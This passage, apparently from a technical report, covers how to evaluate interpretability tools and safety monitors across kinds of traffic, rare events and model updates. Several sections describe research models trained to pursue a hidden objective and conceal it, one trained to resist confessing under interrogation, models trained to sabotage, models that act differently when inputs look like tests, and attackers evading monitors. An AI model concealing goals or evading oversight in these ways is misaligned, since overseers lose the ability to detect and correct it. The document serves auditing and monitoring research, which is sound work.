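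The weights should use the same unit as the score. An average FVE over activations should weight each stratum by its share of tokens, and a miss rate per run should weight each stratum by its share of the runs that contain the behaviour. Publishing the weights lets readers see whether the average changed because of the tool or the traffic.

A report should give the worst stratum's score next to the average. Researchers who study distribution shift call reporting the weakest group's score "worst-group evaluation." Raising the long-context FVE from 0.30 to 0.60 would double it but add only 0.015 to the average, so a team judged on the average has little reason to try. For safety, the worst score matters most when attackers can choose the stratum. The Gemini attention probe that missed 88% of long attacks had a weighted error of only 3.5%, and an attacker who knew this could send long prompts.

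The lowest of many scores is partly low by chance. If 20 strata all have a true FVE of 0.80, each measured with a standard error of 0.03, the lowest measured score will be about 0.74 on average. The team can correct for this by identifying the worst stratum on half of the conversations and reporting its score on the other half.

### When the variances differ

As in the template-marker example, groups with more variance count for more in a pooled FVE, so the team has to combine the errors and variances before dividing:

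$$\text{FVE}_{\text{pooled}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_g w_g S_g}{\sum_g w_g V_g}$$

$S_g$ is the average squared error in stratum $g$, and $V_g$ is the average squared distance from the mean of the whole mix. Suppose the means are equal, but the variance is 10 in chats, 20 in agent runs and 40 in long contexts:

| Stratum | Share of tokens | Variance | Squared error | FVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 70% | 10 | 2 | 0.80 |
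| Agent runs | 25% | 20 | 8 | 0.60 |
| Long contexts | 5% | 40 | 28 | 0.30 |

The weighted error is 4.8 and the weighted variance is 14, so the pooled FVE is 0.66 instead of 0.725.

Differences between the means can raise the pooled score instead. Suppose two equally common strata, chats and agent runs, each have a variance of 10 around their own mean, and each mean is a squared distance of 30 from the overall mean. A tool that always outputs the stratum's mean has an FVE of 0 in both. In the pooled data, its error is still 10 but the variance is 40, so its FVE is 0.75, even though it only distinguishes chats from agent runs. Publishing $S_g$, $V_g$ and the mean used for each stratum lets readers spot such cases and calculate the pooled score for another mix.

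### Different scores can rank strata differently

FVE weights each part of an activation by its variance, whether or not the model uses that part. *Gemma Scope* tested SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B on 1,024 replies by the chat version. Inserting their reconstructions raised the chat model's loss almost as little as inserting those of SAEs trained on the chat model, but the base SAEs did noticeably worse on FVE. *Gemma Scope* suggests that chat training adds some features that have little effect on predicting the next token. Such features could still matter to a monitor, so the small increase in loss doesn't prove that the base SAEs are good enough.

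Loss is even harder to interpret on text the model didn't write. On users' prompts, inserting a base SAE sometimes lowered the chat model's loss, as if the reconstruction were better than the original. The researchers attribute this to chat training, which doesn't teach a model to predict what users write, so the chat model isn't especially good at it. The same problem probably affects tool results, which fill most of an agent run. KL divergence avoids the problem because it treats any change in the model's predictions as error.

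Loss recovered has the additional problem that its baseline changes with the text. Consider these invented losses:

| Stratum | Original model | With the SAE | Activations set to zero | Loss recovered | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 2.0 | 2.3 | 8.0 | 95.0% | 0.3 |
| Test logs | 0.5 | 1.0 | 12.5 | 95.8% | 0.5 |

The SAE increases the model's loss more on logs, but its loss-recovered score is slightly better there. The score compares the SAE's increase with the increase from zeroing the activations, which is larger on logs because the intact model predicts their repetitive text easily.

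A monitor needs a different score, its recall at a fixed false-alarm rate. This is the share of bad cases the monitor catches when the team allows, say, 1% false alarms. The team should set one threshold for all traffic, as it would in deployment, then report recall and false alarms for each stratum. Separate thresholds would hide that a monitor with 1% false alarms overall might have 0.2% in chats and 6% in agent runs. If the production system can identify the stratum and will use separate thresholds, the test should use them too.

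None of these scores establishes that a latent controls what its label describes. To test that, a team has to change the latent and observe the model. Karvonen and colleagues do this with RAVEL, which replaces selected latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". It then checks whether the change has the intended effect, so that the model places Paris in Japan, and whether it leaves other facts alone, so that the model still says people there speak French. Their version covers only cities and Nobel laureates. A team could run a similar test in each stratum by weakening a "test-tampering" latent in short coding chats and in long agent runs, then measuring tampering and ordinary task success in both. The latent might control the behaviour only in chats, even if FVE is equally high in both strata.

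There is direct evidence that scores disagree when they rank SAEs. Chanin found an average rank correlation of 0.44 between the scores when the SAEs were very different, but only 0.08 when they were similar. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that their scores can't sensibly be merged into one. Applying this to strata is an extrapolation, but it would be surprising if scores that disagree about SAEs always agreed about traffic. The claim should therefore determine the score:

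| Claim | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| The tool preserves most of the variation in the activations | FVE, with the error and variance |
| The model behaves almost the same on the reconstructions | KL divergence, or the increase in loss on the model's own text |
| The monitor catches a behaviour | Recall and false alarms at the deployed threshold |
| A latent controls a behaviour | A causal test that also measures side effects |

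### What published tools report

Karvonen and colleagues measure loss recovered on 3,200 passages of 128 tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They leave out the tokens that mark the start and end of a text because some SAEs were never trained on them. Their probing test covers five kinds of text, including source code and several European languages, but cuts every example to 128 tokens. This setup makes SAEs easy to compare, but we can learn almost nothing from the scores about long contexts or agent runs.

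Newer releases haven't necessarily gone further. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) evaluates its SAEs on 1,024-token passages from educational web pages held out from the training data. It reports separate scores for different parts of the model, but not for different types of text. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned their *Gemma Scope 2* SAEs on chats, but their technical paper gives no separate scores for chats. They also compare attribution graphs, which trace how latents influence one another and the next token. The comparison they plot uses only one prompt, an unfinished sentence about an invented "National Data Authority", so it can't show how the graphs' quality varies between kinds of traffic.

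The first *Gemma Scope* is the best example among these SAE releases. It reports results separately for token positions, parts of the Pile, users' prompts and the model's replies, but it includes no agent runs and leaves multi-turn conversations to future work. *Line of Sight* (2025), which studies models that process images, reports loss recovered separately for text tokens, image tokens and both together. For probes, the Gemini error table described earlier is the most detailed, covering several lengths and attack types.

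Scores also depend on how a team handles tokens with extreme activations. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, the share of variance that Qwen Scope SAEs left unexplained was 92 to 220 times higher when the researchers excluded the dominant direction. After they dropped the 0.8% of activations with extreme sizes, excluding that direction made almost no difference. For one GPT-2 SAE, the ratio of the unexplained share without the dominant direction to the share with it was 10.9 on the original activations and 1.03 on normalised ones. Two teams could therefore publish very different scores for the same SAE and text without either making a mistake.

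### A specimen table

A team could publish the following table in its model card, the document that describes a model's uses and limits. The numbers are invented and continue the equal-variance example. Miller recommends giving the number of clusters as well as the number of items, so the table lists both conversations (the clusters) and tokens (the items). The weights are shares of consumer tokens.

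| Stratum | Source and date of data | Sample size | FVE | 95% interval | Known omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats (70%) | Consumer traffic, October 2026 | 2,000 conversations, 2 million tokens | 0.80 | 0.79–0.81 | Temporary chats, users who opted out |
| Agent runs (25%) | Consumer coding runs, October 2026 | 400 runs, 800,000 sampled tokens | 0.60 | 0.56–0.64 | Runs with missing tool results |
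| Contexts over 100,000 tokens (5%) | Consumer coding runs, September 2026 | 60 runs, 120,000 sampled tokens | 0.30 | 0.18–0.42 | Long documents, languages other than English |
| Business traffic | None available | 0 | Not scored | None | The whole stratum |
| Weighted consumer average | The three consumer samples | 2,460 conversations and runs | 0.725 | 0.71–0.74 | All consumer omissions above |
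| Worst scored stratum | Contexts over 100,000 tokens | 60 runs | 0.30 | 0.18–0.42 | As above |

The empty row for business traffic shows that the average doesn't cover it. A bank whose traffic is 10% chats, 60% agent runs and 30% long contexts could apply its own weights and get an average of 0.53. That figure would be a rough guess, because it assumes the SAE does as well on the bank's documents and internal tools as on consumers' coding projects. Scoring even 100 of the bank's own runs would test that assumption.

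## Rare and hostile inputs that a representative sample misses

A row in a table of scores can be empty because the company can't access the traffic, or because the event is so rare that a random sample rarely includes it. If one agent run in 1,000 involves test-tampering, a random sample of 2,000 runs will contain about two cases. If one run in a million helps with a serious cyberattack, the same sample will almost certainly contain none. A sample that matches real traffic therefore contains very few of the events that many safety claims are about.

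### The rule of three

Suppose a team checks $n$ independent runs and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Medical researchers use this rule of three for side effects, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula for trials with few patients. With 300 clean runs, the bound on the failure rate is about 1%. To bound the rate at one in a million, a team needs about three million clean runs. If one of those three million runs failed, the bound would rise to about 4.7 in three million.

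Three million coding runs of 180,000 tokens each total 540 billion tokens. At the speed Goodfire reached with Kimi K2 Thinking, ten nodes would need at least 45 days to process them once.

The calculation also assumes that the team recognises every failure it sees. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied. If reviewers recognise only a share $s$ of failures, the bound becomes $3/(sn)$. With $s = 0.5$, a bound of one in a million requires six million runs. If the team doesn't know $s$, it can't calculate the bound. Williams and colleagues similarly divide the coverage of their replays into a sample-size problem and an auditing problem, and more computing power solves only the first.

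Only bad runs count toward a monitor's miss rate. To show that a probe misses at most 1% of test-tampering, a team needs about 300 tampering runs with no misses. If tampering occurs in one of every 1,000 runs, the team would have to label about 300,000 random runs to find that many.

Extrapolation can reduce the number of cases. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure each query's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This gives information even about queries that haven't yet produced a failure. They convert $p$ to a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$ and fit a line to the ten highest scores:

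$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\psi + b$$

Here $\psi$ is the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds, so the line predicts how bad the worst query will be in a larger deployment. When 900 queries were used to forecast misuse risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. A team could try the same method with a probe's scores on bad runs to estimate how often a score will fall below the alarm threshold, but that would need its own validation. The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

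### Oversampling with known weights

A more direct remedy is to look for rare cases on purpose and keep track of how much the search favoured them. Let $\pi_i$ be the chance that the team selects run $i$ for review, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the run contains tampering and 0 otherwise. The estimated rate among $N$ runs is

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{sample}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Run $i$ enters the sum with probability $\pi_i$ and gets weight $1/\pi_i$ when it does, so on average it counts once. The estimate is therefore right on average, as long as every run that might contain tampering has a nonzero chance of selection.

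Suppose a company has 10 million runs, and a simple search finds 100,000 in which the agent edited a test file. The team reviews 2,000 of these and 2,000 of the others. Each reviewed run has a weight of 50 in the first group and 4,950 in the second. If the team finds 100 cases in the first group and none in the second, it estimates 5,000 cases in total, or one run in 2,000. A random sample of 4,000 runs would have contained about two cases, far too few to test a probe.

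But the rule of three still applies to the second group. Finding no cases among 2,000 runs is compatible with a rate of up to 0.15%, or about 15,000 missed cases, three times the estimated total. Finding a single case in those 2,000 runs would have roughly doubled the estimate. If the team selects runs with the probe it wants to test, or with a search that relies on similar cues, it will mostly find cases that the probe detects easily. It will then underestimate the miss rate unless it also finds enough cases that are harder for the probe to detect.

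The same idea applies to a model's replies. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. When the model always chose the most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

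To avoid sampling so many answers, they added a direction to the model's activations that made harmful answers more likely. They then weighted each answer by the ratio of its probability under the normal model to its probability under the altered one. This matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The altered model has to be able to produce every answer the normal one could, so they mixed some of the normal model's probabilities into it.

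These answers could also be used to test a probe. The team would need to run them through the normal model and record its activations, because the added direction produces activations that don't occur in deployment.

### People and models that adapt

Weights correct for how often each input occurs, but attackers change their inputs in response to the tool. Suppose a monitor misses one attack phrasing in 1,000. By the rule of three, an attacker who tries 3,000 independent phrasings has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. The attacker can then reuse and share that phrasing, so the monitor's miss rate could approach 100% even if the monitor stays the same.

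An attacker may not need much skill to find a phrasing that gets a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues found that even rewrites with no hostile intent could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues limited their misuse forecasts to attackers who don't adapt. To test against those who do, a company can hire people who know how the monitor works and have them try to evade it. Recording how many attempts or hours an evasion took is useful, because the miss rate on past attacks is a poor predictor of the rate on future ones.

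Weights also fail if the model behaves differently when its input looks like a test. Even if a staged scenario matches a real situation in every other respect and has the correct weight, the model's behaviour in it would then differ from its behaviour in deployment. Three million tests without a failure would bound only the failure rate in tests. Sampling runs that have already happened in production is safer in this respect, unless the model can distinguish the runs that a reviewer will read.

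### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

The clearest evidence on how fitting data affects the search for a rare, concealed problem comes from the audits introduced in the first section. For these audits, Marks and colleagues first trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, from a preference for chocolate in recipes to an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why.

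Questioning such a model may reveal nothing. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B. An automated interrogator could get the model to confess its objective until they trained the model to resist. Confessions then fell to nearly zero, even when the interrogator already knew the objective, but the model continued to exploit the biases. A long series of failed interrogations can therefore bound how often a model confesses, but it can't rule out a hidden objective.

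In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken and colleagues gave the Haiku model to AI agents that could chat with it, search its training data and use interpretability tools. An agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. Agents tended to fixate on early ideas, and combining the findings of many parallel agents raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers had also used this model while developing the agents, so agents may succeed less often on a new model.

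An SAE helped these agents succeed only if its training data included the invented documents, and in a real audit nobody knows which documents to include. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that an SAE trained on the invented documents may work mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating documents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their own audit in 2026, using an SAE and a verbalizer fitted only to generic data. They based the auditing agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it didn't know about the original audit. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the audited model knew its odd habits exploited reward-model errors.

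With the verbalizer, agents could do this without access to the model's training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the verbalizer's descriptions of activations throughout the answer, and found references to known reward-model biases, most often at the assistant marker. The SAE gave agents latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

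Agents that used the verbalizer did not find significantly more of the individual habits. It was also unnecessary when an agent could search only the pretraining documents, because a search for "reward model" found the invented study almost immediately. The 2026 audit used different agents and a grader that gave more credit for evidence from inside the model, so its success rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

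Sheshadri and colleagues found some evidence in favour of generic SAEs. They used one that Goodfire had trained on chats with the original Llama model, and examined the 20 latents that fired most strongly at the assistant marker. One fired both where the altered model exploited a bias and on the invented documents. But in the original model, this latent responded mostly to chemistry and technology. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and they didn't test whether an auditor without that knowledge would have recognised the latent.

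### Did the verbalizer's starting weights make the difference?

An SAE starts from random weights, so it can learn a concept only from activations in its corpus. The verbalizer, by contrast, started from weights that already contained the audited model's knowledge of the invented study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues believe that training on generic text taught the verbalizer to express this knowledge. Researchers could test this directly by starting a second verbalizer from ordinary Haiku 3.5 and checking whether it also mentions reward-model biases.

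Evidence from other models suggests that the starting weights aren't the whole explanation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalizers for four base models to twelve fine-tuned copies, each trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The verbalizers had never processed activations from these copies, but their descriptions contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. But the secret words were "moon", "ship" and "snow", common words that any language model has learned. A verbalizer would presumably have more trouble naming an invented study that is absent from its own weights.

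Starting the verbalizer from the audited model also makes its descriptions harder to interpret. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier findings that verbalizers often report information from their own weights instead of the monitored model's. When the verbalizer started as a copy of the monitored model, this may not matter to an auditor who only wants to find out what the model has learned. It does matter for a claim that the model was using what it had learned about reward-model biases when it added the chocolate. One control would be to give the same verbalizer activations from ordinary Haiku 3.5. If its descriptions still mentioned the biases, the activations couldn't be the source.

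A verbalizer might also infer its answer from the conversation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks, descriptions of activations added nothing to what the input text already revealed. This objection seems weaker for the audit, because a chocolate recipe doesn't reveal that the model knows of an Oxford study. It is also hard to apply to *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues had a verbalizer describe the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's, and recovered the secret word for most of their test models. The most informative positions came before the user's prompt, so the fine-tuned model didn't have to write anything.

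The choice of layer is a more practical limit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a concept of reward-model bias. Verbalizers trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An auditor facing an unknown problem wouldn't know which layer to choose, and training a verbalizer for every layer would take a lot of compute. Some knowledge may also be impossible to put into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it.

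### Three claims and the data they need

Measuring a tool's average accuracy on current traffic requires a random sample of that traffic. Hostile examples can't replace this sample because they don't show how often the tool raises false alarms on ordinary users. Ordinary traffic can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Williams and colleagues found that auditing their replays would have caught calculator hacking before release, even though no one had written a test for it.

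To show that a probe misses at most 1% of a specific failure, such as test-tampering, a team needs many examples of that failure. When the failure is rare, the only realistic way to get them is to collect or stage cases deliberately, which is why OpenAI presents Deployment Simulation as an addition to adversarial testing and not a replacement. The examples should be independent and varied, since testing the probe on 300 edits to the same test file would reveal little about how it performs on other codebases. The 1% bound then applies to the kinds of tampering in the collection. If it is meant to cover attackers who adapt, the team also needs new attacks from people who have studied the probe.

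*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) makes a suitably narrow claim. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. None of the saboteurs had been trained to hide its behaviour. Even if the three were a random sample of such models, the exact formula would still put the upper bound on the miss rate at 63%.

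No amount of data can establish that a model has no hidden failures of any kind. The rule of three requires a definition of failure and a known chance of recognising one, and neither exists for a problem nobody has imagined. A high reconstruction score doesn't rule out such failures either. In a synthetic test with known true features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of them while explaining 71% of the variance.

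The best available evidence probably comes from planting problems in models and counting how many an audit finds, but this measures success only on problems that someone thought to plant. Anthropic's *AuditBench* does this with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours. Interpretability tools helped mainly with the easier models. Tools that produced accurate evidence often did not improve the auditing agent's results, sometimes because the agent made little use of them.

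A clean audit should therefore lower an auditor's suspicion only a little. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective like the one in the Haiku audit. If the audit would find such an objective 42% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance to about 6%. With a single agent that succeeds 13% of the time, the chance falls only to 8.8%.

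## Re-testing tools as traffic and models change

A clean audit, an FVE or a miss rate is evidence about one version of a model. Users find new tasks for a model over time, such as when accountants start giving spreadsheets to a coding assistant. Developers also update the model while users' tasks stay the same. Either change can make an interpretability tool less accurate. New tasks require new text, while a new model may only require running the existing text through it and refitting the tool.

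### A two-by-two test

To tell the two causes apart, a team needs the old model's weights and samples of traffic from before and after the change. It scores the same unchanged tool on all four combinations. If $E(m,t)$ is the tool's error with model $m$ on traffic $t$, then

$$\Delta_{\text{model}} = E(\text{new},\text{old}) - E(\text{old},\text{old}), \qquad \Delta_{\text{traffic}} = E(\text{old},\text{new}) - E(\text{old},\text{old})$$

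$$\Delta_{\text{joint}} = E(\text{new},\text{new}) - E(\text{new},\text{old}) - E(\text{old},\text{new}) + E(\text{old},\text{old})$$

Suppose an SAE's squared error is 2.0 with the old model and old traffic, 2.2 with only the new model, 3.0 with only the new traffic, and 4.0 with both. The new model adds 0.2, the new traffic adds 1.0, and the remaining 0.8 appears only when both change. Refitting the SAE to the new model on old traffic would leave most of this increase.

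The team also has to decide which model writes the replies. If both models process the same finished transcripts, only the activations differ, but at least one model is reading replies it didn't write. If each model answers the same prompts, the replies are on-policy, but $\Delta_{\text{model}}$ then includes changes in how the model writes. For a tool that monitors the assistant's turns, it makes sense to run both comparisons.

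Published results for one kind of probe fill all four cells. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained linear probes on four base models to recognise harmful requests. The training data was XSTest, whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" He then applied the probes unchanged to reasoning models that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the same base models on a stronger model's outputs. Prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, can stand in for new traffic. Averaging his AUROCs over the four base models gives:

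| | XSTest prompts | OR-Bench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.904 | 0.740 |
| Distilled model | 0.904 | 0.747 |

Almost all of the loss came from the change in prompts. The layer choice differed slightly between the two columns, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.16.

AUROC measures only ranking, though, and the probes' false alarm rates changed more than their ranking did. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but harmful-sounding prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. Thresholds also transferred poorly between datasets. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones.

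### Do dictionaries survive chat training?

Chat training is a much bigger change than most updates, so it is a useful test for SAEs. In experiments from 2024, researchers trained one SAE on a base model and another on its chat version, using text from the Pile for both. They then scored both SAEs on the chat model's activations:

| Chat model | SAE trained on | FVE | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
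| Mistral-7B | Base model | 0.609 | 98.85% |
| Mistral-7B | Chat model | 0.692 | 99.01% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | Base model | 0.592 | 97.64% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | Chat model | 0.761 | 95.75% |
| Gemma v1 2B | Base model | −14.99 | 25.32% |
| Gemma v1 2B | Chat model | 0.791 | 99.40% |

As in *Gemma Scope*'s test of base SAEs, FVE clearly declines on Mistral-7B while the loss-based score barely changes. On Qwen, the base SAE did better on loss recovered but much worse on FVE. Gemma v1 2B is the exception, with a squared error about 16 times the variance. The researchers found that chat training had changed this model's weights by an unusually large amount.

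These scores exclude activations of extreme size, which make up less than 1% of the total and mostly occur at beginning-of-sequence and line-break tokens. With those included, the base SAE's FVE on Mistral-7B's chat model fell to 0.322. Fine-tuning it on 5 million of the chat model's activations raised the score to 0.654. An SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens reached 0.694, so fine-tuning recovered most of the loss with 1/160 of the data. *Gemma Scope 2* later also used fine-tuning for its chat SAEs.

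But the 5 million activations came from Pile text, so this fine-tuning corrected only for the change of model. On the chat model's replies to about 50 instructions, the base SAE had an FVE of 0.497, and the SAE trained on the chat model did only slightly better, at 0.544. Adapting the SAE to a new model using the old kind of text evidently isn't enough when the text has changed too.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, separated the two changes more carefully in six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained their SAEs on base models processing web text. Switching to chats from LMSYS-Chat-1M raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. The unexplained variance barely changed for the Qwen2.5 models, which the researchers attribute to conversations in the models' pretraining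 data. They did not score the chat models on web text, so they could not test whether the two changes interact.

### Good reconstruction with outdated labels

A small increase in error might suggest that the latents still mean what they used to. To check, Galichin and colleagues ran identical web text through each base model and its chat version. They selected the tokens where the two activations differed most, about 13% to 17% of the total, and compared the latents that fired:

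$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{latents active in both models}}{\text{latents active in either model}}$$

The overlap ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Each SAE used 100 latents per token, so only about 18 to 67 of the 100 were the same in both models. The paper calls this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning changes when existing concepts become active more than it creates new ones. Some of the difference could come from swaps between near-duplicate latents, which would matter less.

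Their case study on refusal in Gemma 2 2B is more worrying for monitoring. For each model, base and chat, they listed the 64 latents that fired more on harmful than on harmless instructions by the widest margin. Only five latents were on both lists. They then used each list to approximate the chat model's refusal direction and removed that approximation from the chat model's activations. The share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10% with the chat model's list, but only to about 70% with the base model's list.

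A team that had chosen its "harmful request" latents on the base model would therefore have monitored mostly the wrong ones on the chat model. Only the chat model received a template, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole difference. The researchers also did not test written labels directly. But if a latent fires on different text after an update, a label based on its old top-activating passages can become wrong, and reconstruction scores would not reveal the error.

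### Probes and steering vectors after an update

The largest test of old probes on updated models is by Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*. He trained linear probes for four properties on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then applied 12 kinds of update. Some were quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. Others were LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights, or QLoRA, which does this on a quantized model. Across 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer, update and random seed, the results were:

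| Update | Median change in AUROC | Share that lost at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% |

How much a probe degraded depended as much on the property it detected as on the update. Across all updates, 57.1% of probes for personal data lost at least 0.05 AUROC, compared with 7.9% of those for refusal. The loss was also larger at the low false-alarm rates where monitors operate. For harmful requests, median AUROC fell by only 0.024, but recall at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points.

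This conflicts less with Tsatsos's results than it seems to, because Duan's stable refusal probes also used XSTest. However, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports that fine-tuning two Qwen2.5 models on examples of refusals lowered the AUROC of XSTest probes by about 5 to 10 points on a 100-point scale. Even on a single dataset, a good result after one update is therefore weak evidence that a probe will work after the next.

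When a probe fails after a model update, the new model usually still encodes the information the probe detected. In Duan's tests, retraining on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. He also tried a repair that needs no labels. He ran the same prompts through the old and new models and fitted a matrix $A$ that maps the new activations onto the old ones. He then applied the old probe $p$ to the mapped activations, computing $p(Ah_{\text{new}})$. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it. He leniently counted a probe as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUROC, but the probes for personal data and harmful requests returned to about their original scores. Fitting the matrix requires the old model, which is another reason for a team to keep its weights.

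Bakker and Louizos instead designed probes that depend less on any one model's coordinates. Their probes describe each activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. The version that combined several layers lost between 0.1 and 4.2 points in the same refusal test. It can also work across unrelated models, where ordinary probes performed at chance, but it sometimes fails badly. Probes that predict whether a model will solve a mathematics problem had an AUROC of 0.524 after transfer to GPT-OSS-20B, while probes trained on that model reached about 0.785. A team without labelled data from the new model wouldn't have noticed the failure.

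Steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour, show a similar pattern. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) moved vectors that improve mathematical reasoning between base, instruction-tuned and mathematics versions of the same model, and most transfers kept part of the benefit. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that every direction differs between independently trained models, so a team must fit a rotation from one model's activations to the other's before transferring a vector. Changes in traffic can also cause failures. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), vectors extracted from prompts that elicit a writing style had much weaker effects on the same model when it summarised text or wrote emails.

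### Verbalizers on fine-tuned models

A verbalizer takes far more compute to train than a probe, so reusing one saves more. In an appendix, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report good transfer between fine-tuned versions of a model, but caution that they did not study it carefully. They usually start from an early post-training version of Claude, and the resulting verbalizers seem to work on the pretrained model and on other versions. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains its verbalizers, which answer questions about activations, on an ordinary chat model and uses them on fine-tuned versions without further training.

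Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested the reuse of verbalizers directly on lightly fine-tuned versions of four models. FVE fell noticeably only for the largest, Llama-3.3-70B. To measure how much fine-tuning had changed the activations, they defined the activation shift:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{\|h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{old}}\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Both activations come from the same token of the same prompt and are rescaled to equal length. $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the old model's activations on neutral prompts. A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means fine-tuning moved the activation about as far as activations on neutral prompts typically differ from each other.

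A verbalizer refitted to an updated model can perform much worse than the old one. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word without saying it. A question-answering verbalizer trained on the original model named the word in 94% of tests. Verbalizers trained on a model with the same secret word named it in only 35%, and those trained on models with other secret words named it in 71%. The word was still detectable inside the verbalizers that failed to name it.

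One plausible explanation is that these verbalizers learned to ignore the secret word because it influenced every training activation but was never part of a correct answer. A hidden objective could similarly affect every activation in a corpus. The gap was smaller for models trained to refuse questions about the word, and the experiment used only five words and one base model. Still, the result is a good reason to keep the old verbalizer and compare its descriptions with the new one's.

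### A maintenance routine

1. Keep a frozen test set. Save its exact tokens, labels, old activations and scores by stratum, and run it on every new version before release. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) does something similar during training, using an unchanged SAE to measure how far latents move on the same 115 neutral prompts. If the chat template changes, the team should test both the old and the new rendering.
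2. Draw a fresh sample of traffic every month and after each release, and label it with its date. Score the tool on each stratum, and use the classifier test to look for changes in the text.
3. Record reconstruction error and latent firing rates on live traffic. This requires storing only running totals, so it exposes less user data than saving activations.
4. Re-check the labels of latents that support a safety claim. Reviewers should read new passages in which the latent fires weakly as well as strongly, and repeat any causal test behind the label.
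5. Reset probe thresholds on the new model and recent traffic.
6. Run the old and new tools side by side for a while, and investigate cases where they disagree.

Part of the fifth step needs no labels. Suppose one run in 1,000 contains test-tampering, and the team sets a threshold that flags 1% of recent runs. Of every 1,000 runs, the probe flags ten, and at most one of those can be a true case. The false-alarm rate is therefore between 0.9% and 1%. But this calculation doesn't measure recall, so the probe could still be missing every case.

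### What each alarm can miss

| Alarm | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Higher error on the frozen set | New tasks, and latents that now fire on different text |
| Higher error on live traffic | Problems in rare traffic, which hardly affects the average |
| Changed firing rates | A latent that fires as often as before, but on different text |
| Large activation shift | A small change along the one direction a probe uses |
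| Classifier separates old and new traffic | A new behaviour in one run in 1,000 |
| Lower recall on labelled cases | New forms of the behaviour |

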